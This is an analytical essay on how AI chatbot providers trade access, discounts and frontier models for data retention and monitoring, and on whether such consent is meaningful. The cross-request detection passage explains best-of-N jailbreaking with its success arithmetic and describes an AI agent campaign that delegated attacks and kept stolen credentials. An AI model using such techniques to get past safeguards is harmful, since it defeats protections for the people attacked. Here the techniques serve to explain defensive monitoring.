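OpenAI has a similar exception for Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. During Daybreak sessions, OpenAI may use content from a personal account to improve its models even if the user has opted out, which it says helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The opt-out still applies to the person's other ChatGPT use. This condition of access is fairly narrow because it applies to a risky kind of work and has a stated safety purpose, although OpenAI's wording, "improve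 our models", covers more than safeguards.

A strong reason not to let users switch off safety monitoring is that someone planning to use a chatbot for fraud would be among the first to do so. This supports checking for misuse, and perhaps keeping records for a few weeks so that investigators can follow up. It is a much weaker reason to use the same records to make a model better at coding, which is why an opt-out from training is workable.

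Opting out of training does exclude people from some safety research, such as the study of ChatGPT conversations by Williams and colleagues. If a model gives bad advice to someone who has opted out, such a study will miss it, and OpenAI's misuse systems may miss it too because the user did nothing wrong. The companies' settings therefore preserve their ability to detect misuse better than their ability to detect bad answers.

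### Trackers and the cookie banner

It is hard to tell from the training switch or the safety exception what other companies receive. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, most of them at the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, studied this in nine chatbot services. They examined the code of the websites and the eight available Android apps, and monitored what the services sent while running under different cookie choices, subscription tiers and privacy settings.

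The researchers identified 44 outside organisations, and every service used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent third parties material from conversations, such as web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. They often included a persistent user identifier, which let the recipient link the material to a particular user. A title alone can be revealing, since chatbots typically write titles that summarise the conversation.

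Some providers put shared conversations on public pages with no access control, so a tracker that received the page's web address could read the entire conversation.

Some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing those cookies reduces the number of companies that receive data. But the cookie banner looks just like the one on a shopping site, and people who click "accept" to get rid of it probably don't expect this to affect who learns about their conversations. The study shows what the services sent but not what the recipients did with it. Even so, these disclosures are hard to defend as part of a bargain for safety, because advertising companies have no role in finding dangerous answers.

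### Payment for shared traffic

Businesses that use models through an API have the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on their traffic unless they opt in, so it offers some of them *tokens* in return for doing so. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure and price use of their models.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an eligible organisation that shares its prompts and the model's responses gets up to one million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Organisations in the two lowest usage tiers have limits a quarter as high. The newest models covered belong to the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI uses the shared data to identify usage patterns, measure quality, and inform future evaluation and training.

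OpenAI launched the offer in December 2024 and planned to end it in February 2025. It extended the offer to April and then, in *Good News! Extended*, replaced the end date with a promise of 30 days' notice. The offer still stood in September 2026. OpenAI also processes up to seven evaluation runs a week for free for organisations that share them, and charges less to run some customised models if it receives their training data.

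In effect, OpenAI processes one token for free for every token it can keep, up to the daily limit. Above the limit, the customer pays the normal price but still shares all the traffic from the projects covered by the setting. OpenAI also charges in full for a request that crosses the limit, so a customer that has used 975,000 of its million free tokens pays for all of a 30,000-token request. A busy customer can therefore share far more tokens than it gets for free, and would do better to share only some of its projects, which OpenAI allows.

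The people who wrote the prompts may get nothing in return. Suppose a small company runs a homework helper on OpenAI's API and turns on data sharing. The company saves money, and the students' questions go to OpenAI. Only an owner of the organisation's account can accept the offer, and by sharing data the organisation confirms that it has the necessary permissions. OpenAI also tells customers not to include sensitive or confidential information, but the company can't know in advance what a student will type, and the offer includes no step in which OpenAI asks the students for permission. This problem doesn't arise when developers share only their own experiments.

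Anthropic runs a narrower scheme for organisations that use Claude Code, its coding tool, through its API. Members of the Development Partner Program share their coding sessions, which Anthropic may use for training and stores for up to two years. In mid-2025 Anthropic gave members a discount on each token in return, including nine cents off per million tokens read from the cache, but the discount ended on 31 July 2025. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* now presents joining as a voluntary way to improve Claude and mentions no discount.

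As with OpenAI's offer, an administrator joins on behalf of the whole organisation, but under Anthropic's terms all members will learn of the enrolment. Programmers can then keep personal matters out of their coding sessions, but they can't refuse, because the setting applies to everyone in the organisation. If the organisation later leaves the programme, Anthropic can still keep the sessions it has already received for up to two years.

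## Business customers: access to the strongest models in exchange for retained logs

Providers train on business customers' data only if those customers opt in, so the main dispute between them is about retention. A bank that sends a client's file to a model wants to know who will keep a copy, for how long, and who can read it. In June 2026 Anthropic made retention a condition of using its strongest models. Large customers objected, and within three months Anthropic offered them different terms.

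### The usual arrangement

By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI can keep them longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also lists 30 days as the standard setting.

Customers with sensitive data can apply for *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contractual setting under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them. Both companies decide which customers get it. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which is reasonable, since OpenAI can no longer review what those users did.

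Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. Anthropic can store content when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it may know that a request looked dangerous without having the request itself.

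Some features also fall outside ZDR because they have to store data. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and uploaded files are kept until they expire or the customer deletes them. This retention is partly a technical necessity, since Anthropic has to hold a batch until the customer collects the results, but 29 days is a long time to allow for that.

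Customers can easily call a feature that their data arrangement doesn't cover. If a hospital using Anthropic's setting for health data does this, the API usually returns an error. If a law firm with zero data retention (ZDR) does it, Anthropic may process the request normally and store the data under that feature's own policy. The firm's programmers have to check a table to find out which features ZDR covers.

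### Anthropic's rule of 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic designated both as "covered models" and required 30-day retention of prompts and responses on every platform that offered the models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

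Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements and customers couldn't opt out. The rule changed nothing for consumers, or for businesses without ZDR, because Anthropic already kept their data. Businesses with ZDR could keep ZDR for older Claude models, so those that refused lost access only to the newest ones.

Customers could also split their work between workspaces. An administrator can turn on retention for one workspace, accepting the terms in a dialog box, and keep zero data retention (ZDR) everywhere else. A bank could then use Fable 5 for ordinary programming and an older model for client files. Until an administrator turns on retention, the API rejects a workspace's requests to Fable 5 with a message that the workspace "must have data retention enabled".

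Anthropic wanted the logs for *cross-request detection*, which means finding patterns of misuse that are visible only across several requests, sessions or accounts. Anthropic's June help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sending 300 versions of a strangely worded prompt from the same account is hard to explain innocently, even though one such prompt on its own may mean nothing.

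Retained logs also make it easier to see espionage and extortion campaigns as a whole. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Sometimes the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a company's stolen credentials, each request may look normal, and only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft.

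Anthropic also expected the data to help it reduce false alarms, according to the June announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*.

These are good reasons to keep records for a while, but they don't justify a period of 30 days rather than 10 or 60, and a patient attacker could spread a campaign over several months. They also don't show that Anthropic itself has to hold the records, since on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform the retained data stayed with the cloud provider from the start.

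### Limits on training and human review

Anthropic said it would not train models on the retained data without the customer's express permission. Its June help page also said employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that blocked copying and exporting, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access.

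Anthropic had loosened this wording by July in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Reviewers still had to use "a controlled access path", but flagged content was now an example of when they could use it, rather than one of only two permitted cases. Anthropic also replaced "potential serious harm" with "potential harm" and removed the sentence about copying and exporting. In June it had said it would keep data beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or a legal duty, but in July it also allowed this for data flagged by an automated system.

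Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers did, but a compliance officer who approved the June terms would have had a weaker written promise a month later without agreeing to anything new. Flagged prompts could also be kept for much longer than the 30 days in the headlines, up to two years according to Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

### Why large customers objected

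Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* that Microsoft offered Fable 5 to its cloud customers but temporarily blocked its employees from using it because its lawyers wanted to examine the retention terms first. Employees could still use other Claude models with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific problems that banks, hospitals and law firms had. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. It also has internal rules about how to store and audit sensitive data. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on drug safety. The company's own reviewers already have the training and clearance to read this material, but Anthropic's reviewers don't.

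Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, adds that storing proprietary data violates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is too sweeping, because the GDPR protects personal data and allows companies to store it under certain conditions. The firms' duties of confidentiality better explain why so many of them held back.

According to Anthropic, most of the companies understood why monitoring was useful. They objected to Anthropic holding the data and to strangers reading it. A compromise was possible because Anthropic mainly needed the analysis.

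In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Because Anthropic can't train on the logs and expects to lose sales by requiring them, it probably does want them for detecting attacks.

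### OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's revision

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. It didn't name Anthropic, but most readers would have known which company it meant.

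OpenAI's promise is less absolute than its announcement suggests. In its current documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from specific customers for particular models if it notifies them in writing. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have people review it.

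Anthropic therefore imposed log retention on everyone who used certain models, while OpenAI kept the power to impose it on individual customers. OpenAI's approach affects fewer innocent businesses, but customers can't know in advance whether they will be singled out, and they have to trust OpenAI's judgement about what counts as a severe risk.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sophia reported for Reuters that Anthropic planned to let business customers keep the data on their own cloud infrastructure. Her source said Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's promise can't have prompted the plan. But it did give customers an alternative while they waited.

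Anthropic announced the plan, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. EFS stores the data in the customer's cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems check it. The customers Anthropic consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

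EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic offered some customers temporary ZDR for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this offer to eligible customers' internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude can extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check every request under ZDR.

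EFS reached public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that eligible organisations can now use it on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and that support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

### Retention is still the default

Anthropic did not drop the retention requirement in September, although Willing's headline gives that impression. Her article explains that the new system would arrive in phases. Bonifacic's (2026) headline, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, is more accurate.

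In late November, Anthropic still kept prompts and responses from covered models for at least 30 days by default. There were now six covered models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's API documentation from early December has the same rule, with exceptions for customers that use EFS or that Anthropic has expressly authorised to use the older form of ZDR.

A business that wanted to use Claude at that point had these options:

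| Option | Who stores prompts and responses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model, default terms | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Any business for Fable; approved partners for Mythos |
| Fable with temporary ZDR | Nobody at the provider, with exceptions for law and misuse | Eligible customers, mainly for internal applications |
| Covered model with EFS | The customer, in its own cloud account | Eligible organisations |
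| Older model with ZDR | Nobody at the provider, with exceptions for law and misuse | Approved customers |

EFS gives customers control over where their records are kept and who reads them, but it doesn't let them avoid retention. The Stack noted in September that customers still had to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

### Identity checks for cybersecurity work

Providers can also ask for proof of who the customer is. A security engineer testing whether a flaw can be exploited makes much the same request as a criminal would, and models often refuse both. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber in June, makes its models refuse less often when the request comes from a person or organisation that OpenAI has vetted.

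Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to do, and verify their identity. OpenAI doesn't approve everyone, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. Approved users must work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to their customers.

The checks increase with the risk. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red covers advanced testing and is open only to approved organisations. Both tiers reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue users still face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, a stronger model. Red organisations need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

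Daybreak doesn't include ZDR by default, as was already true under OpenAI's June terms, but members can get it approved separately. An organisation that uses ZDR with GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's terms for that model are therefore close to Anthropic's, since a customer can keep its data out of the provider's hands but can't avoid monitoring across requests.

Identity checks can replace some monitoring, because people are less likely to attack a hospital from an account in their employer's name. They don't help much against a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a verified user's password. OpenAI therefore has a reason to ask for both identity checks and monitoring to address the danger that a more permissive model creates.

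Individuals get a worse bargain than businesses, since they can't apply for the Red tier and their opt-out from training doesn't cover Daybreak sessions.

### What employers can see

Companies accept these terms, but their employees type most of the prompts. When an administrator turns on retention for a workspace, the provider starts storing the prompts of everyone in it.

Employers can also keep their own records, often for much longer than the provider does. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve data about how its members use Claude, including their chats, files and projects. Anthropic keeps the API's activity feed for six years. It keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers, from tools such as Claude Code, for the same period unless the organisation has set its own limit. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period.

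Six years is about 73 times the 30 days that banks disputed. A transcript from a coding tool can show much more than the finished program does, such as how often a programmer asked for help, which basic questions she asked, and how long she spent on an approach that didn't work. An employer might keep these transcripts to investigate a data leak and later use them to decide whom to promote.

Some settings protect employees, but the employer decides on nearly all of them. The Compliance API doesn't capture sessions on an employee's computer if ZDR applies to those sessions. Organisations with Anthropic's health-data setting keep transcripts of sessions on employees' computers for only 30 days. Chats on Claude's website follow the organisation's chosen retention period, unless the employee deletes them sooner.

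Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a person's emails, documents and meetings, gives employers similar access to employees' chats. It stores employees' prompts and its answers in their work mailboxes, where authorised administrators can search them with Microsoft's compliance tools.

EFS also affects employees. When Anthropic's system detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the employer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, but the employer controls the storage that holds them. OpenAI likewise expects customers to investigate alerts with information from their own systems. A bank is clearly better off if its own staff do the review, but an employee might prefer a stranger at Anthropic because the stranger has no say over her career.

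She might gain from the change in other ways, since a colleague is more likely to recognise that an odd request was part of her job. But the customers that negotiated EFS were employers. Anthropic describes a design process with security, product, compliance and delivery teams, but doesn't mention employee representatives. Whether employees can validly consent to such monitoring is a separate legal question.

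### The Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Dutch public institutions used their buying power with more regard for the people in the records. SLM Rijk, which manages the central government's dealings with large software suppliers, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, had the consultancy Privacy Company assess the risks of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The assessment, published in December 2024, identified four high risks. Microsoft hadn't made clear what personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot. People who asked Microsoft for their data got incomplete and confusing answers. Copilot could also produce false information about people, which a busy employee might believe. SURF advised its members not to use the product for the time being.

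SURF and SLM Rijk then negotiated with Microsoft, which made changes and promised further improvements. By September 2025, SURF no longer rated any risks as high, and it replaced its advice against using Copilot with advice to be cautious. The two remaining medium risks were that Copilot could still produce inaccurate personal data and that Microsoft kept usage data for 18 months with people's names replaced by codes.

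These negotiations achieved what an individual employee could hardly have managed. A university lecturer can ask Microsoft for her data, but she can't inspect the product's traffic or make Microsoft explain an incomplete reply. SURF could pay experts to do this, and its advice could affect purchases across the sector. It still didn't get everything it wanted, and the talks mainly covered what Microsoft collects. A better contract doesn't stop a university from searching its own employees' prompts.

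### What bargaining power achieved

Large businesses won concessions from Anthropic that now let them hold the logs and the encryption keys, and have their own staff review what the system flags. Few consumers get to help draft the terms they accept, but Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said the bank had helped to shape these safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

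These customers had other advantages besides their size. Many had legal duties that made a refusal credible, such as a bank's duty not to hand over client data. They could keep using older Claude models or wait for OpenAI's offer. They also employed people who could tell Anthropic exactly which arrangement they would accept.

Smaller businesses benefit less. They can apply for EFS, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. They also need someone who can configure the storage and investigate the alerts. A ten-person accountancy firm may therefore get the default terms even if its data is as sensitive as a bank's.

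Consumers gained nothing from the dispute. Anthropic's ZDR doesn't cover its Free, Pro, Max or Ultra plans, and OpenAI's doesn't cover Free, Go, Plus or Pro. A good reason not to copy EFS for consumers is that the alerts would go to the account holder. A company's security team can investigate an employee, but a fraudster would ignore alerts about his own account.

That reason doesn't apply to every benefit available to businesses. Eligible organisations can get an audit log of when Anthropic's staff accessed their data. A similar log for consumers would show, for example, whether anyone had read a woman's questions about her mother's medicines. It would have to omit active investigations to avoid warning suspects, but it wouldn't otherwise weaken Anthropic's ability to detect misuse.

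## Whether agreement given for a benefit is meaningful consent

Wells Fargo helped shape the terms under which Anthropic monitors it. But most people who accept monitoring are only given a button, which they press to get the benefit that follows. Whether that counts as consent depends on five conditions, which doctors, researchers and privacy regulators all use in much the same form.

The person needs *information* about what the company will collect, why, who will see it and for how long. She also has to *understand* it, since a company can publish everything and still leave her with the wrong idea. Her choice has to be *voluntary*, meaning that nobody has forced her into it or left her no other option (European law has its own test for this, "freely given" consent). It has to be *specific*, so that agreeing to one use doesn't mean agreeing to another. She also has to be able to *withdraw*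 it later.

People can meet these conditions to different degrees. Patients rarely understand an operation as well as the surgeon does, but their consent still counts. How much understanding is enough depends on what is at stake, so one click may be enough for a weekly count of software crashes and far too little for five years of someone's medical questions.

### What people know when they agree

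*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that chatbot companies' privacy policies are substantially longer than those of other software, hard to read without a college education, and still very vague. Even a user who reads the whole policy can't tell from a phrase like "improve our services" whether an engineer will read her chats.

The information is also scattered. A Stanford team comparing six US companies had to examine privacy policies, linked subpolicies, FAQs and guidance in the chat interfaces (Stanford University, 2025). A conscientious user who read only the main policy could easily miss a rule that mattered to her, such as OpenAI's training exception for feedback.

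Even when a policy is complete and clear, the product's design can lead users to disregard it. A user can know in the abstract that the company keeps her messages and still write as if nobody will ever read them. Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* He argues that the chat window invites people to confide in it, although nothing like a doctor's or lawyer's duty of secrecy protects what they type.

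Few people are likely to read the policies in any case. Cawley (23 September 2026) reported that the leading chatbots' privacy policies take over 20 minutes to read. At 250 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, 20 minutes is about 5,000 words.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people read privacy policies and terms of service before accepting them. They asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could open its privacy policy or use a "quick join" button to accept it unseen, and 74% accepted it unseen. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. All the students then had to go through the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

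In the end, 97% agreed to the privacy policy and 93% to the terms. The researchers had planted clauses in the terms saying that NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. The researchers found that 98% of the students missed these clauses.

Older people did only slightly better. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, the same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Altogether, 91.4% agreed to the policy, which let NameDrop switch on their camera or microphone at any time, and 83.4% agreed to terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

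NameDrop probably exaggerates how careless people are. Participants in the second study thought they were reviewing a site before its launch, and the researchers had told them their accounts could be deleted afterwards, so they had little to lose. But people don't seem to read much more when the product is real. The same paper cites a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites, in which fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

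Shorter policies might not solve the problem. Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner also titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, explains that most students saw the policies as a nuisance on the way to something they wanted to do. He doubts that length and complexity are the only obstacles, and suggests giving people the kind of help they get with their taxes.

AI might provide that help. *Can gen AI be a privacy expert?* (AUT, 2026) describes research from Auckland University of Technology suggesting that tools like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could help people understand privacy policies. That would address the 20 minutes of reading. But an assistant can't get a definite answer from a vague sentence, or tell a user what someone will infer from her chats three years from now. Even Perry and Ammari's privacy researcher had trouble with that kind of question when she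 had her car's log in front of her.

### Small rewards

Bundled consent also depends on what people will accept in return for their data, which is often very little. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* while MIT was giving thousands of its students digital wallets, the software that stores a currency like bitcoin. This let them compare what students said about privacy with what they then did.

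In one part of the experiment, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a pizza. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. In another part, the researchers listed the wallets in random order. The order affected which wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data.

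Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to their stated preferences. The researchers conclude that the usual safeguard of telling people what will happen and letting them choose is unlikely to work.

People may tell researchers they care about privacy and still sell it for little. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) disagrees that this shows they don't care. He suspects they can't tell what the risk is, and he designed an experiment to distinguish that explanation from temptation.

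Cofone offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if he could publish their name and favourite drink on a website, or a $5 voucher if he couldn't. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website, and would receive the voucher at the same time either way. Someone who fears temptation should want to choose the private option at once, while someone who is unsure of the risk should want to wait.

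In the control group of 119 people, 63 took the $7, 30 took the $5 and 26 (22%) waited. The share who waited was 14% when waiting cost a dollar and 61% when deciding immediately cost a dollar. Cofone interprets this as a preference for keeping options open.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in the last group could get an extra dollar by waiting, and many may have waited for the money. A fairer comparison is between the 17 of 118 people who paid a dollar to keep their options open and the 12 of 120 who paid a dollar to lock in their privacy. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Still, about a third of the people in the control group who chose immediately turned down $2 to keep a coffee order private, so many people do value privacy for its own sake.

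The price people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In an earlier experiment that Cofone describes, people wanted more than five times as much money to let researchers publish their information as they would pay to prevent its publication. For other goods, the ratio is typically about three. So a company that logs everyone will find few buyers for a private plan, while a company that logs nobody will find few people willing to sell it permission at the same price. Poor sales of a private plan therefore don't show that the other customers are happy for the company to log them.

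### Banners, defaults and separate purposes

*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) studied ordinary people making real choices on thousands of websites, whereas the students choosing wallets were all at one university and NameDrop was fictitious. The 563 participants, all US internet users, installed a browser extension that showed one of six cookie banners, chosen at random, when they came to a new site. They first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the websites where it could, so refusing had real effects.

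When every option was equally easy to reach, participants in ordinary browsing accepted all cookies 61% of the time and rejected them 14% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they closed the banner without choosing. Hiding "reject all" behind a settings menu cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Hiding "accept all" instead cut acceptance by 43 points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had effects of less than four points.

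This suggests that regulators should worry more about extra clicks needed to refuse than about bright buttons. GM's second screen is an extreme case because it had no separate button for refusing Smart Driver.

The experiment also shows that silence is an unreliable sign of agreement. Among the participants, 52.2% believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance. If people who close banners hold this belief at the same rate, about half of them accept cookies on these sites while thinking they have rejected them.

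On the neutral banner, only 3% of choices in the first phase accepted some kinds of cookies and not others. Across the experiment, when people chose selectively, 83% accepted cookies for preferences and functionality and only 7% accepted cookies for choosing and delivering advertisements. These people took more trouble than most, so their views may not be typical. But they judged the two purposes so differently that a company would have learned very little about what they wanted if they had given a single yes to both.

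Chatbot agreements combine purposes that differ at least as much. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that Christakis examined how providers may use conversations for training, have human annotators review them and make money from them. Separate switches would let people accept one of these uses and refuse the others. But the 3% figure suggests that most people would leave the switches alone, so the company's defaults would still determine what happens to most chats.

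Companies also have to act on a refusal. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in the chatbots Oliveira and colleagues tested, 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after the user rejected cookies. Some of these services may do necessary work such as processing payments, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five refusals failed. But clicking "reject" doesn't stop a chatbot from contacting other companies.

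### Threats, offers and what the user had before

Someone can fully understand a bargain and still have no real choice about it. Philosophers address this problem by distinguishing threats from offers, because an agreement normally binds someone who accepts an offer but not someone who gives in to a threat.

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a *baseline*, which is what would have happened in the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than the baseline, as when a robber demands a wallet that his victim would otherwise have kept. It is an offer if accepting would leave the person better off and refusing would change nothing, as when a café asks $3 for a coffee and the customer can keep her money and go without.

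"Expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. The proposal seems like an offer compared with what usually happens, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave in the first place. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which correctly classifies this proposal as a threat.

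In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to leave her with less than she has a right to, which is her moral baseline, and she has no acceptable alternative to giving in. A surgeon doesn't coerce a patient by proposing the one operation that would save her life, even though she may have no alternative. Wertheimer also argued that a deal can be voluntary and good for both sides and still exploit the weaker one.

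Whether a service tied to monitoring is an offer or a threat depends on whether the user has a right to the service without the monitoring. Nobody has a right to a free chatbot, so a company that provides one in return for logs is making an offer. GM's customers are a harder case, because they had already bought their cars when they saw the warning about losing automatic crash response. A buyer who reasonably thought she had paid for that safety feature faced something much closer to a threat.

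A translator might pay $20 a month for an AI service that keeps none of her text. If the company proposes to charge her $15 in return for storing her prompts for 30 days, she can refuse and keep the same service at the same price, so the proposal is an offer on either baseline. It is still an offer if she badly needs the $5, although the company might then be exploiting her. Forbidding the discount would only leave her with less money.

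Suppose instead that the company removes the option of using the service without logs. From next month it will store everyone's prompts, and the price will stay at $20. The translator is worse off than before whether she accepts or leaves, so compared with the usual course of events, this is a threat. The answer is less clear if the comparison is with what she has a right to. If she paid for a year in advance because the company promised not to keep her text, the company is threatening to break its promise. But if she pays monthly and gets fair warning, it has probably just stopped selling a product she liked, as any business may.

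Wertheimer's second condition matters a lot here. A user can leave if three competitors sell the same tool without logging. But she may have spent years building glossaries she can't export, or have clients who insist on this particular tool. In that case the company can make her accept terms she would have refused as a new customer.

Even if removing the unlogged option isn't coercive, the translator's decision to stay afterward is much weaker evidence of consent than her accepting the discount. If she accepts the discount when she could have kept the unlogged service, the company learns that she prefers $5 to an unlogged service. If she stays after the company removes that option, it learns only that she prefers a logged service to none.

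Companies can also present a removal as a discount. The company could raise its price to $25 and then take off $5 for customers who allow logging. The translator would again pay $20 for a service that logs her, or $5 more than before to avoid logging. Whether a discount is real depends on the terms that came before it. Compared with the earlier terms, Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 falls somewhere between an offer and a removal, since customers could keep using older models without logs but could no longer expect new ones on the same terms.

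### Changing one's mind

The translator should also be able to reverse her decision, although withdrawing can't undo training already done on her data. With the discount, she can easily go back to paying $20, and the company can delete the data it holds. If logging is a condition of using the service, she can withdraw only by giving up the service, which becomes harder the more she relies on it.

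Withdrawal matters more when the terms keep changing, because users may end up with different terms from the ones they agreed to. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* finds that companies edit chatbot privacy policies mainly when they release products or when regulators act, and that the edits are concentrated in a few parts, including those about what the company itself collects.

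Cofone therefore argues for a strong right to have data deleted. If people agree while they are unsure of the risk, they should be able to change their answer once they know more. The proposal is sensible whether or not his experiment shows what he thinks it does.

### In defence of the trade

Defenders of bundling can reply that these objections would also rule out consent to ordinary contracts. Hardly anyone reads the contract when they hire a car or open a bank account, yet people who hire a car plainly do agree to pay for it. Reading everything would also be foolish. Participants in the banner experiment visited an average of 53 websites in a week, and at 20 minutes per policy, reading all the policies would take nearly 18 hours.

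Sensible people rely instead on shortcuts such as a company's reputation, and the banner experiment suggests these work fairly well. Farronato and colleagues found that participants generally understood what cookies do. They were more willing to accept cookies from sites they knew, and less willing on adult, political and government sites, where tracking could reveal more about them. People who clicked without thinking wouldn't have shown this pattern.

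On this view, offering payment shows respect. A company that offers the translator $5 has to tell her that it wants her prompts, put a price on them and accept that she may say no. GM, by contrast, recorded its customers' driving and gave them badges. Banning the $5 offer to protect the translator would treat her as unable to manage her own affairs, and the company would still have just as much reason to collect data quietly. The economist George Stigler, whom Cofone quotes, argued in 1980 that voluntary deals about information need no intervention under the usual conditions of competition.

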